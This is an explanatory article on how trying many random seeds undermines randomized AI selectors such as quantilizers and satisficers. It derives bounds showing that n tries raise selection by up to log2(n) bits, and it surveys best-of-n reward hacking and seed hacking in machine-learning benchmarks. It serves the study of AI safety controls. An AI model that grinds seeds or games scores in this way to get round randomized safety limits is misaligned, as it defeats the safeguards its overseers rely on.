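# Seed grinding: how trying many random seeds turns randomized AI selection back into search

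## Why an AI system would choose at random, and what the seed decides

Seed grinding is the practice of trying several random seeds and keeping one that gives a preferred result. A seed is the number from which a program calculates all its random-looking choices, so the same seed always gives the same pick. Seed grinding matters for AI safety because some proposals for safer AI systems have the system draw at random from a set of good or acceptable options instead of taking the one that scores highest. The draw protects people only if nobody steers it, and a party that can look at the results of many seeds and keep a favorite is steering it. The pick that party publishes looks no different from an honest one.

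### Why taking the highest score is risky

A maximizer is a system that always takes the option with the highest score. Whether the score comes from a formula or from a model trained to predict what people will approve of, it usually leaves something out. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose score ignores whether it causes a crash. A plan that earns one dollar more and crashes the market then ranks above a plan that leaves the market intact. In a more general statement of the problem, quoted in a research agenda on AI alignment (Taylor et al., 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Giving up something unscored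 doesn't lower the score, so the system will give up a great deal of it for a small gain.

Errors in the score do harm too, even when the score covers everything that matters. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this with drafting basketball players on height alone. Ability tends to increase with height, but the trend is weaker among the tallest candidates. Harder search can also reach options so unusual that the score is no longer related to the goal at all, and this problem may not show up in weaker searches.

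Much current work on the problem concerns best-of-n, which means drawing n samples and keeping the one with the highest score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate what the item is worth. As n grows, so does the chance that the winning sample ranked first because its score overestimated its quality. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. In the case they call reward hacking, it rises to a peak and then falls while the score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to scores that are accurate only on typical samples, since searching for the top score favors atypical ones.

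Robots show the same effect on some tasks, though more search on a flawed score can still help on average. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, let a robot policy propose up to 75 candidate movements at a time and had a simulator choose the best. They then deliberately added errors to the simulator. When the errors affected the predicted positions of objects, the robot succeeded at handing over a soda in five runs out of ten with 5 candidates, but in only one out of ten with 75. The researchers picked out that task because the effect was strong there. Across all 60 of their test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% under an error-free simulator.

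### Why a safety check leaves a choice

One response is to put a checker in front of the choice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification states the property the system must have, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, to the extent that the world model is right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such research under guaranteed safety by design.

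A checker that certifies options one by one often passes several of them, so something else has to decide which one the system carries out. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro each. Eleven mixes meet this instruction, even before counting the different shops and routes.

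If an AI system always takes the certified option with the best score, it tends to pick unsafe options that the checker has misjudged, because an unsafe shortcut often scores well on the task. No rule that relies on the checker's predictions can remove such an option, because the checker predicts that it is safe. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discards every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the most useful of the rest. They applied it to decisions they had already recorded, so that only the number of candidates changed. The rule chose a movement that was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. This rise may be partly because the researchers left out decisions in which no candidate passed, and those become rarer as the number of candidates grows.

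Dima and colleagues would use the remaining freedom to apply further safety criteria, such as ones that favor conservative behavior. That is sensible where good criteria exist, but each criterion is another imperfect score, and a strong enough search can exploit its errors too. A random draw involves no search that could exploit such errors. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple will very probably be sound, even if the person taking it doesn't know which one is rotten. A random draw offers no protection if half the heap is rotten.

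### The base distribution and two kinds of selector

The proposals draw actions at random from a base distribution, which is a trusted spread of options, such as the actions careful people would take, each weighted by how likely those people would be to choose it. Choosing evenly among all possible actions would be useless, because most sequences of words or motor commands accomplish nothing and some do damage.

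Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, built a selector on this idea and called it a quantilizer. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from what remains. An engineer can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution, scoring them, and picking one of the best ten at random. Setting q to 1 reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, the selector approaches a maximizer restricted to options that the base distribution contains.

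A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing as an alternative to maximizing. In their research agenda, Taylor and co-authors describe a gap in this idea. Suppose someone tells a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and a satisficer could accept that plan because it clears the threshold. The kind relevant here is a randomized satisficer, which picks at random among the acceptable options instead of taking the first one it finds.

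How the system picks among acceptable options greatly affects how likely it is to choose an unusual one. If it samples from the base distribution, restricted to options above the threshold, it behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution above the threshold. If it instead lists the acceptable options and gives each an equal chance, a very unusual option can become far more likely. For example, a plan that careful people would choose once in 10,000 times has a one in eight chance on a list of eight acceptable plans, which is 1,250 times higher. This multiple is the plan's probability ratio, its probability under the actual selection divided by its probability under the base distribution.

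### Taylor's guarantee and what it assumes

The case for the quantilizer rests on a cap on that ratio. Write D(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The options that survive the cut hold a share q of the original probability, and the quantilizer scales them up until they add to 1. An option well inside the cut ends up with D(a)/q, an option below it with zero, and one that straddles it with something between. So for every option:

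Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, meaning harm that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know which options carry it. As long as no hidden cost is negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives:

expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected hidden cost under the base distribution) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm, on average, as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Suppose that one of 1,000 equally likely plans would do $1 million of unscored damage. The base distribution's expected damage is $1,000. If the bad plan happens to have the top score, a maximizer picks it every time and does $1 million of damage. A 0.01-quantilizer picks it one time in ten, for an expected $100,000, which is exactly the limit. Taylor also showed that no other selector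 does better under the same cap, because the quantilizer gives the best-scoring options as much probability as the cap permits.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on hidden costs never being negative. A negative hidden cost is a benefit that the score leaves out, and such benefits can cancel out harms in the average. Suppose 1% of the options do 100 units of hidden harm and another 1% do 100 units of hidden good. The base distribution's average hidden cost is zero, so the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer, 100 times that average, is also zero. But if the harmful options are also the top-scoring ones, the quantilizer picks one of them every time and does 100 units of harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a bound that allows for hidden benefits. If no option's hidden benefit exceeds b, and the base distribution's expected hidden cost is k,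 then the quantilizer's is at most (k + (1 − q)b) / q. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only copying the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

The base distribution must also be acceptable, because the guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of that distribution's. A tenfold increase may be tolerable when the original risk is negligible, but not when it is serious. Taylor and co-authors say the main problem with quantilizers is that they need a base distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q appears to improve performance, so operators have a reason to keep lowering it until something fails, possibly without notice. MIRI lists repeated use as another weakness. If each of two separate draws can make an option up to 8 times likelier, a particular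 pair of options can become up to 64 times likelier, which matters if the harm comes from the combination.

*Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Few experiments have tested it. In 2019 Carey found that quantilizers beat a maximizer on all three simulated tasks he tried but clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one. More recently, Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments included a related selector, which draws among 75 candidates at random but favors high scores. When the simulator exaggerated the arm's response to commands, a moderate amount of randomness raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. With noise in the predicted object positions, the gain was smaller, and a very weak preference for high scores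 lost most of the benefit of having a score. These gains are modest and come from a selector without Taylor's cap. The argument for the quantilizer still rests mostly on the inequality above, which holds only if the draw really has the probabilities it assumes.

### What the seed decides

A computer program is deterministic, so it gives the same output whenever it starts from the same input. To make a random choice, it normally runs a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a seed into a long series of numbers with no visible pattern. A different seed gives a seemingly unrelated series. Engineers value this because they can record the seed and later repeat an experiment exactly or trace a fault.

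In a quantilizer that runs this way, the seed determines which samples the program draws from the base distribution and which of the best ones it picks at the end. Once the options, scores and code are fixed, a given seed always produces the same option, so all the randomness has to come from how the seed was chosen. Taylor's cap applies if the seed was chosen without regard to its result.

Suppose that a checker has certified eight plans, that careful people would choose each about equally often, and that the operator wants to pick one at random. A toy rule is to multiply the seed by 387 and keep the last three digits. Each plan gets 125 of the 1,000 possible endings, so 000 to 124 selects option 1, 125 to 249 selects option 2, and so on until 875 to 999 selects option 8. The rule is fair in the sense that any 1,000 consecutive seeds select each option exactly 125 times. If the operator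 uses seed 41, the product is 15,867, which ends in 867 and selects option 7.

Now suppose that the operator would prefer option 5, perhaps because it is the cheapest to carry out. The operator tries the next seed, looks at the result, and carries on:

| Seed | Seed × 387 | Last three digits | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 15,867 | 867 | 7 |
| 42 | 16,254 | 254 | 3 |
| 43 | 16,641 | 641 | 6 |
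| 44 | 17,028 | 028 | 1 |
| 45 | 17,415 | 415 | 4 |
| 46 | 17,802 | 802 | 7 |
| 47 | 18,189 | 189 | 2 |
| 48 | 18,576 | 576 | 5 |

Seed 48 selects option 5, so the operator stops. A real generator scrambles its seed far more thoroughly than this rule, so nobody could guess a good seed by inspection. But the operator can still easily find one by trying many, because running the generator on each seed takes a tiny fraction of a second.

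An honest draw gives option 5 one chance in eight. An operator who keeps trying seeds until option 5 appears is certain to get it, just as a maximizer would be if it scored options by the operator's preference. If option 5 is also the plan the checker misjudged, the search defeats the purpose of the random draw, which was to make choosing that plan unlikely. This happens without anyone tampering with the checker, the list or the generator. Limiting the search to n tries limits the damage, because the cap on the probability ratio can then rise from 1/q to at most n/q.

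A try is one seed whose result a party sees before deciding whether to keep it. It doesn't require bad intentions. An engineer who sees option 7, thinks it looks odd and runs the program again has made two tries. Changing anything else to the same effect also counts, even if the seed stays the same. For example, if seed 41 selects the seventh plan on the list, an operator who sees that result can renumber the list to make the favored plan seventh. If someone with no stake in the result supplies the seed, the operator can't choose the seed but can still renumber the list.

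After the draw, the operator publishes the list of plans, the rule and the seed 48. An auditor multiplies 48 by 387, gets 18,576, reads off 576 and confirms that the rule selects option 5. The check would also succeed if the operator had written down 48 at the start and accepted whatever it gave, because the published list, rule and seed would be the same. The operator doesn't publish the seven discarded seeds, so the auditor can't tell from this check which happened.

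## Calculating how much selection n tries buy

An operator who tries n seeds and keeps one of them can make any given option at most n times likelier than an honest draw would. The operator can only end up with an option that at least one of the seeds selects. The chance that an option comes up at least once in n tries is no more than n times its chance of coming up in one, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. If an honest draw selects option a with probability Q(a), then:

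probability of a after n tries ≤ n × Q(a)

This holds however the operator decides which seed to keep. The operator can look for the cheapest plan or one that hurts a competitor, stop early, or change their mind halfway through. The results of different seeds don't have to be independent, as long as each seed on its own gives every option the probability it would have in an honest draw.

### From n tries to a cap of n/q

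In an honest q-quantilizer, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, which is Taylor's cap. Substituting this gives:

probability of a after n tries ≤ n × D(a) / q

Trying n seeds raises the cap on the probability ratio from 1/q to n/q, the same cap as a (q/n)-quantilizer. An operator who announces a 0.1-quantilizer and tries 1,000 seeds can offer only the guarantee of a 0.0001-quantilizer. Expected hidden harm could reach 10,000 times that of the base distribution, instead of 10 times.

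Selection can be measured in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which choosing can raise an option's probability, so one bit is a doubling. Factors multiply, so their bits add. A 0.1-quantilizer has log2(10), or about 3.3, bits by design. Trying n seeds adds at most log2(n) bits, which is 1 bit for two tries, about 3.3 for ten and about 10 for a thousand.

The same count appears in cryptography. *Trust enhancement by multiple random beacons* considers services, called beacons, that publish random numbers for anyone to use. One way to combine two beacons is to feed both numbers into a hash function, which scrambles them into a string of binary digits. A dishonest operator who sees the other beacon's number first can set m digits of the result to chosen values by trying about 2^m numbers. The paper puts the practical limit at several dozen digits, and three dozen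 would take about 69 billion tries.

For rare options the cap is almost exact. If each try selects a particular option with probability p, independently of the others, then all n tries miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. An operator who wants that option therefore gets it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of finding the wanted plan at least once in n tries is very close to np when np is much smaller than 1, and approaches 1 when np is large. An operator who wants option 5 out of eight equally likely plans has a 66% chance of finding it within eight tries, and needs 35 tries for a 99% chance. In the earlier example of a plan that does $1 million of damage, a 0.01-quantilizer picks the plan one time in ten. If the operator wants that plan, ten tries raise the expected damage from $100,000 to about $651,000.

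In these formulas, n is the number of tries the operator was prepared to make, even if they stopped sooner. An operator who would have tried 1,000 seeds but likes the first one has skewed the odds as much as one who finds the same option on the 900th. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case with no limit, where the search continues until a result is acceptable. If a share w of the results is acceptable, each acceptable option becomes 1/w times as likely, and the search takes 1/w tries on average. Holding out for option 5 makes it eight times as likely, which is 3 bits of selection, and takes eight tries on average.

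Beirami and colleagues also give a way to estimate the bits from a single search of this kind. For a search that took M tries, the estimate is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M − 1), divided by 0.693. Seed 48 in the earlier example was the eighth try, so the estimate is 3.7 bits, compared with a true value of 3. The estimate is right on average but very rough for any one search; for example, it is zero whenever the first try succeeds.

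No cleverer use of the n draws gets around the limit. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) examines how many draws from one distribution are needed to pick one that follows a different, target distribution. The classic method, which John von Neumann published in 1951, needs a number of draws proportional to the largest factor by which the target raises any option's probability. Approximating the target can take fewer draws, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a proof by Block and Polyanskiy that every approximate method also needs a minimum number. Suppose an honest draw selects a harmful option once in 100,000 times, and an operator wants it selected nine times out of ten but would accept eight. Block and Polyanskiy's result rules out doing this with fewer than 80,000 tries, and the exact formula above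 gives about 161,000.

The same limit holds when the rule is to keep the highest score. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training language models to reproduce best-of-n choices, derives a formula that multiplies each option's original probability by two factors. One is a penalty for low rank, which never exceeds 1, and the other lies between 1 and n, so their product cannot exceed n.

All these limits assume that the only way to learn what a seed selects is to run the generator on it. The toy rule from the previous section, which multiplies the seed by 387 and keeps the last three digits, violates this assumption. Because 387 × 323 is 125,001, which ends in 001, multiplying any desired ending by 323 gives a seed that produces it. An operator who wants the ending 550, and with it option 5, calculates 550 × 323 = 177,650 and uses the last three digits, 650, as the seed, without any search. Designers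 of cryptographic generators try to rule out such shortcuts, but designers of ordinary statistical generators often don't.

### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The cap n/q is a worst-case measure, since it limits the largest probability ratio that any option can have. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) defines this quantity alongside several averages. Research on best-of-n more often reports an average called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each option's ratio and average these logarithms, weighting each option by how often the operator ends up with it. If P(a) is the probability of option a after n tries, then:

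KL divergence = sum over all options of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The result is zero when extra seeds change nothing. The formula uses the natural logarithm (ln), so dividing the result by ln(2), about 0.693, converts it to bits.

For best-of-n there is a simple expression for this average. Suppose the operator ranks all possible results on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), arranged so that an honest draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability at rank u by n × u^(n−1), a standard result that appears in *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on when best-of-n backfires. With ten tries, the factor is 10 at the very top, 3.9 at rank 0.9 and only 0.02 in the middle. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the results that the operator keeps gives:

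ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For large n, keeping the best of n tries gives about log2(n) − 1.44 bits of selection. It falls short of log2(n) because many of the kept results come from slightly below the top, where selection raises a result's probability by a factor smaller than n.

Many papers gave this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Any number of draws can at most turn an even chance into certainty, which is 1 bit, yet the expression keeps growing with n. It is derived as if every draw gave a new result, so it is accurate only when repeats are rare. If no option has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ before conversion to bits. For ten tries and options no likelier than one in 100,000, that is 0.0018. *Information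 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives another proof of the limit that also covers continuous outcomes, where the expression is exact if scores vary continuously and no two outcomes share a score.

Beirami and colleagues also studied the win rate of best-of-n, which is the chance that its pick outscores a single fresh draw, with a tie counting as half a win. They proved that it is at most n/(n + 1). The n tries and the fresh draw make n + 1 draws in total, and each is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is a poor guide to danger because it can get close to 100% after a few tries. It can reach 90.9% with ten tries and 99.9% with a thousand, and another 999,000 tries raise that maximum by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

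KL divergence can also be small when the risk is serious. Suppose an honest draw selects a particular option once in 100,000 times. An operator tries 1,000 seeds, keeps that option if it comes up, and otherwise keeps the first seed. This makes the option 995 times likelier, yet the KL divergence is less than 0.1 bits because the operator still keeps an ordinary result about 99% of the time.

Mroueh's bounds on the Rényi divergences connect the average with the worst case. These divergences have an adjustable number α, and a higher α gives more weight to large ratios. For 1,000 tries, the bound is 8.5 bits at α = 1, where the measure equals KL divergence, and 9.0 bits at α = 2. It approaches log2(1,000), or 10.0 bits, as α grows without limit. For limiting a rare harm, log2(n) is the appropriate bound, since the harm may come from the option with the largest ratio.

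### What the numbers mean for a harmful option

Consider a 0.1-quantilizer whose base distribution contains some harmful options with a combined share of one in a million. Suppose that all of them score well enough to be in the top tenth. An honest draw then selects one of them with a probability of one in 100,000. The table shows how that changes when an operator who wants a harmful option tries n seeds:

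| Tries (n) | Bits of selection, log2(n) | Upper limit on KL divergence, in bits | Cap on the probability ratio, n/q | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The bits and the KL divergence measure the change from an honest quantilizer. The cap measures the change from the base distribution, so it includes the quantilizer's built-in factor of 10.

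At first, each tenfold increase in n makes the harm ten times likelier. This stops somewhere between a thousand and a million tries, because the chance can't exceed 100%. An option with a base share of one in a million reaches that limit when it becomes a million times likelier, so the cap of ten million in the last row no longer constrains these options.

These figures also apply to an operator who doesn't want harm but wants something that only the harmful options offer, such as a very low price. If the operator's preference has nothing to do with what makes the options harmful, the chance may stay near 0.001% even after many tries. A designer who doesn't know what the operator wants has to plan for the figures in the table.

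The calculation also works backward, from a tolerable risk to a number of tries. As long as the harm is rare, its chance is at most n times the base share divided by q. So the permitted number of tries is:

n ≤ (tolerable chance of harm) × q / (base share of harmful options)

In the example, a tolerable chance of one in 10,000 allows ten tries. The calculation's weak point is the base share, because nobody knows exactly which options are harmful. If the true share is ten times the estimate, two tries are already too many.

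### When extra tries stop helping

With K equally likely options, an operator can at most raise the favorite's chance from 1/K to 1. This makes the favorite K times as likely, so selection can't exceed log2(K) bits, however large n is. For eight plans, the limit is 3 bits. Eight tries give 2.4 bits, 35 give 2.99, and a million give practically no more than that.

Beirami and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely options. In each case it leveled off once n was about as large as the number of options.

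A draw can be unsafe even when the ceiling is low. Three bits are far fewer than most of the counts in the table above, but they are enough to let an operator pick any of eight plans, including any that the checker misjudged.

When options have unequal probabilities, each has its own ceiling, and rarer options have higher ceilings. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five options has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence first levels off at about 2 bits, while best-of-n settles on the second-best option. It climbs again when n reaches about 10,000 and the best option starts to turn up, then levels off for good at 13.3 bits. So even if selection seems to have leveled off after a few hundred tries, a larger search may still reach a rare and much-desired option.

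In practice, n depends on how many results the operator can test. Seeds are plentiful, since even a 32-bit seed has 4.3 billion possible values, but the operator has to find out what each one selects and whether that is better than the alternatives. When the list of plans is fixed and the operator knows which one to look for, this may take a microsecond per seed, or a second for a million seeds.

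Testing seeds can also take a lot of work. If the seed controls the sampling as well as the final pick, and each draw generates and scores 1,000 plans, then 1,000 tries means generating and scoring a million plans. If the operator can't judge a plan without a trial run, each try requires one.

Some systems slow testing down on purpose. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) studies beacons that use a verifiable delay function, a calculation that is slow to carry out but quick to check. Testing G seeds one after another takes G times as long as testing one, so a deadline reduces the number a cheat can test. But a cheat with enough machines can test the seeds at the same time, and a cheat whose machine is three times as fast as an honest participant's can test three seeds in the time allowed for one. A delay therefore firmly limits n only if the number and speed of the machines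 are also limited.

### One master seed or a separate seed for each draw

Many systems make a long series of draws. An operator can supply a separate seed for each draw, or a single master seed from which a fixed rule calculates the seed for every draw. Someone who tries 10,000 master seeds sees 10,000 complete series and keeps one, so the limit applies to the whole series. If the series has ten draws, any given combination of ten picks can become at most 10,000 times more likely, which is a total of 13.3 bits across all ten draws.

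With separate seeds, the operator can grind each draw on its own. If the operator divides the same 10,000 tries equally among ten draws, each draw gets 1,000 tries and can gain up to 10.0 bits. The factors multiply, so a particular combination of ten picks can gain up to 99.7 bits. The limits on KL divergence also add up across draws. Beirami and colleagues proved this for language models that write a text in blocks and keep the best of n versions of each block. The total limit is 85 bits with 1,000 tries on each separate seed, compared with 11.8 bits for 10,000 tries on a master seed.

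Suppose a series has ten draws, each with eight equally likely options, and the operator has a favorite in each. Without seed grinding, the chance that all ten favorites are selected is about one in a billion. If one master seed determines the whole series, trying 10,000 master seeds raises the chance to about one in 107,000. If each draw has its own seed, 1,000 tries per draw make it practically certain. With 10,000 master seeds, the operator still has a 91% chance of getting the favorites in four chosen draws, but only a 26% chance in five.

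A master seed doesn't help in the same way against a single bad pick, because the operator can use all 10,000 tries to influence one draw, ten times as many as a separate seed gets in this comparison. Suppose each draw has a one in 100,000 chance of selecting a harmful option, and the operator wants this to happen somewhere in the series. Trying 10,000 master seeds gives a 63% chance of success, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 tries on each separate seed. The operator sees ten picks from each master seed, or 100,000 in total, but only 10,000 from the separate seeds. With 1,000 master seeds, the operator also sees 10,000 picks, and the chance is again 9.5%. A master seed is therefore most useful when the danger lies in a combination of picks, and it still needs a limit on n.

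The operator can test a master seed only against draws whose options are already known. Nobody can see what the seed will select in later draws whose lists don't exist yet.

Grinding adds to the selection that quantilizers do by design. That selection also builds up over a series of draws, a weakness MIRI noted in repeated use. Ten honest draws from a 0.1-quantilizer already allow up to 33.2 bits of selection for a particular combination of outputs. With 1,000 tries at each draw's separate seed, the limit rises to 132.9 bits.

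### What changes if the operator also wants a high score

A quantilizer ranks options by an official score, but an operator who grinds seeds may rank them by something else, such as cost or personal advantage. If that preference is unrelated to the score, grinding doesn't improve the average score of the options users get, but it can make any option in the top fraction q up to n times as likely to be chosen.

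If the operator wants a high official score, grinding amounts to keeping the best of n quantilizer picks. This is similar to using a stricter quantilizer, but not identical. With q = 0.1 and ten tries, the kept option falls within the top 1% of the base distribution about 65% of the time, whereas the pick from a 0.01-quantilizer run once always does. Both methods can make an option at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

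The factor n × u^(n−1) shows which harmful options grinding makes likelier, because it depends on where an option ranks within the top tenth. A harmful option at the very top becomes n times likelier than in an honest draw. One at rank 0.9 becomes 3.9 times likelier with ten tries, but over 300 times less likely with 100 tries, because the operator nearly always finds something better. Grinding for the official score can therefore reduce some risks, but it increases the risk from options whose high scores are wrong, which is the risk a quantilizer is supposed to limit.

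How true quality varies with rank determines whether more tries raise or lower its average. *Whether or Where?* calculates this average by weighting the quality at each rank u by n × u^(n−1). If quality rises all the way to the top rank, more tries help. If it drops near the top, average quality can peak and then decline as n grows, because a large n puts nearly all the weight on the highest ranks. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking.

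The gain in score slows down long before the risk does. Mroueh proved that, if very high scores are no more common than under a bell curve, the average gain can't exceed the square root of twice the KL divergence, measured in standard deviations of the honest score. That is at most 1.7 standard deviations for ten tries, 3.4 for a thousand and 5.1 for a million. Gains can be larger if extreme scores are more common. Under the bound, going from a thousand tries to a million adds at most a few standard deviations to the score, but it raises the chance of harm in the table above from 1% to near certainty. An operator who wants a better score gets much of the benefit from the first few tries.

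The limits on how much selection n tries can produce apply to all of these cases, since an operator's preferences are another way of ranking results. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n can make a language model break its safety rules if the score rewards rule-breaking.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with limited output?

Counting bits has also led to an argument against quantilizers altogether. *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, a 2021 LessWrong post by itaibn0, argues that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer that can output only a few bits. More precisely, a maximizer limited to k bits of output does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−k, give or take a fixed number of bits.

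If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that k bits can describe has a share of that distribution not much smaller than 2^−k. A quantilizer that keeps a top fraction no larger than this share can select only that strategy or others that score at least as well, so it can match the maximizer.

itaibn0 in effect uses seed grinding to show that the maximizer can match the quantilizer. A pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of strategies, each a fair sample from the base distribution. About one in 2^k is in the top 2^−k fraction. The maximizer goes down the list until it finds one of these and outputs only its number. For k = 10, about one strategy in 1,024 qualifies, so the first 5,120 have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. Any number up to 5,120 fits in 13 bits, which is 3 more than k. The number works like a seed, and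 the bits needed to write it down grow with the logarithm of the number of tries.

The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure because they are equivalent to controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, which people at MIRI had already considered and generally found unsatisfactory.

A quantilizer is meant to have a small, known number of bits of selection, so the equivalence doesn't justify that conclusion. A 0.01-quantilizer has 6.6 bits, fewer than the 8 that computers normally use to store one letter. That is enough to choose among about a hundred plans that careful people might have produced, but far too few to write a new plan from scratch.

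How much a given number of bits of selection can achieve depends on the base distribution. If it consists of random motor commands, q has to be extremely small before the system achieves anything. Nearly all of the system's performance then comes from selection, so the comparison with an unrestrained maximizer is fair. If the base distribution is a good imitation of careful people, most samples are already sensible and a few bits can be enough. The post's argument is therefore strong against quantilizers that start from random behavior but weak against the kind Taylor proposed.

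Allowing only a few tries also limits the benefits. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it uses a lot of computing power for the advantage it brings. Both are good reasons to doubt that quantilizers can compete with maximizers.

The post's argument becomes stronger when a system acts many times, because a budget that is harmless for one decision may not be harmless over a year of decisions. At 3.3 bits per draw, 1,000 draws allow about 3,300 bits, or 415 bytes, which is enough to spell out a short program.

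Seed grinding weakens the protection that quantilizers provide, even for a single draw. A designer who sets q to 0.1 intends to allow 3.3 bits of selection. If the person who supplies the seed can try a million of them, the limit rises to 23.3 bits, of which 19.9 come from the tries. Making q ten times larger or smaller changes the total by only 3.3 bits, so the designer can keep the total small only by also limiting the number of tries.

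## What seed selection has done in machine learning and AI research agents

Most of the evidence about seed selection comes from training and evaluating machine-learning models. The experiments described below show how much a result can change when only the seed changes, and how much of the gain from selection remains on new seeds. None of them grinds the seed of a quantilizer or a satisficer.

When a developer trains a model, the seed usually sets the model's starting values and the order of its training examples, so each seed produces a slightly different model. Trying a seed takes a whole training run, so developers can try far fewer seeds than an operator who draws from a fixed list of plans, where each try takes a microsecond.

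### How far a seed can move a score

In 2021 David Picard tested thousands of random seeds to see how much they affect computer-vision models. His study inspired later work on seed hacking, which means picking the few seeds that make a new method look better than an old one.

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, ran a similar scan with 500 random seeds in each setting. They trained image classifiers with and without differential privacy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures. Private training adds random noise at every step so that the model reveals little about any single training example, and the seed also determines that noise. The protection is measured by ε (epsilon), with smaller values meaning stronger privacy and more noise.

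| Training | ε | Average accuracy | Worst seed | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, not private | – | 77.56% | 76.03% | 79.64% |
| From scratch, private | 4 | 60.20% | 57.90% | 63.47% |
| Fine-tuned, not private | – | 98.32% | 98.17% | 98.33% |
| Fine-tuned, private | 0.5 | 96.15% | 95.39% | 96.61% |

A developer who trained from scratch and kept the best of the 500 seeds would gain 2.1 points of accuracy without differential privacy and 3.3 points with it at ε = 4. Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on other images, so the seed matters less and the gains are much smaller.

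These gains are about as large as the theory allows. If scores follow a bell curve, Mroueh's bound limits the average gain from 500 tries to 3.2 standard deviations. The best seed was 3.1 standard deviations above average without privacy and 3.5 at ε = 4. The second figure can exceed 3.2 because the bound applies to the average over many searches.

A lucky seed can raise accuracy enough to make a method look like progress. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 published techniques for private training. One of them, an extra normalization layer, raised accuracy by about one point at ε = 8, while the best seed in their scan at the same ε beat the average by two points. Only 7 of the 11 techniques fully delivered their claimed improvements outside the settings of their original papers, and the claims for some of the other four rested on results from a single run.

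### When choosing a seed is legitimate

Choosing a seed can be legitimate. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that a seed is a setting that developers should tune like any other, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly a model adjusts at each step. Nobody can explain in advance why one seed would work better than another, so developers usually train with several random seeds, keep the model that does best on validation data (examples set aside for such choices), and then measure it on separate test data. Some of the winner's validation score is luck, which has no reason to recur on the test data, but any real advantage of the model carries over.

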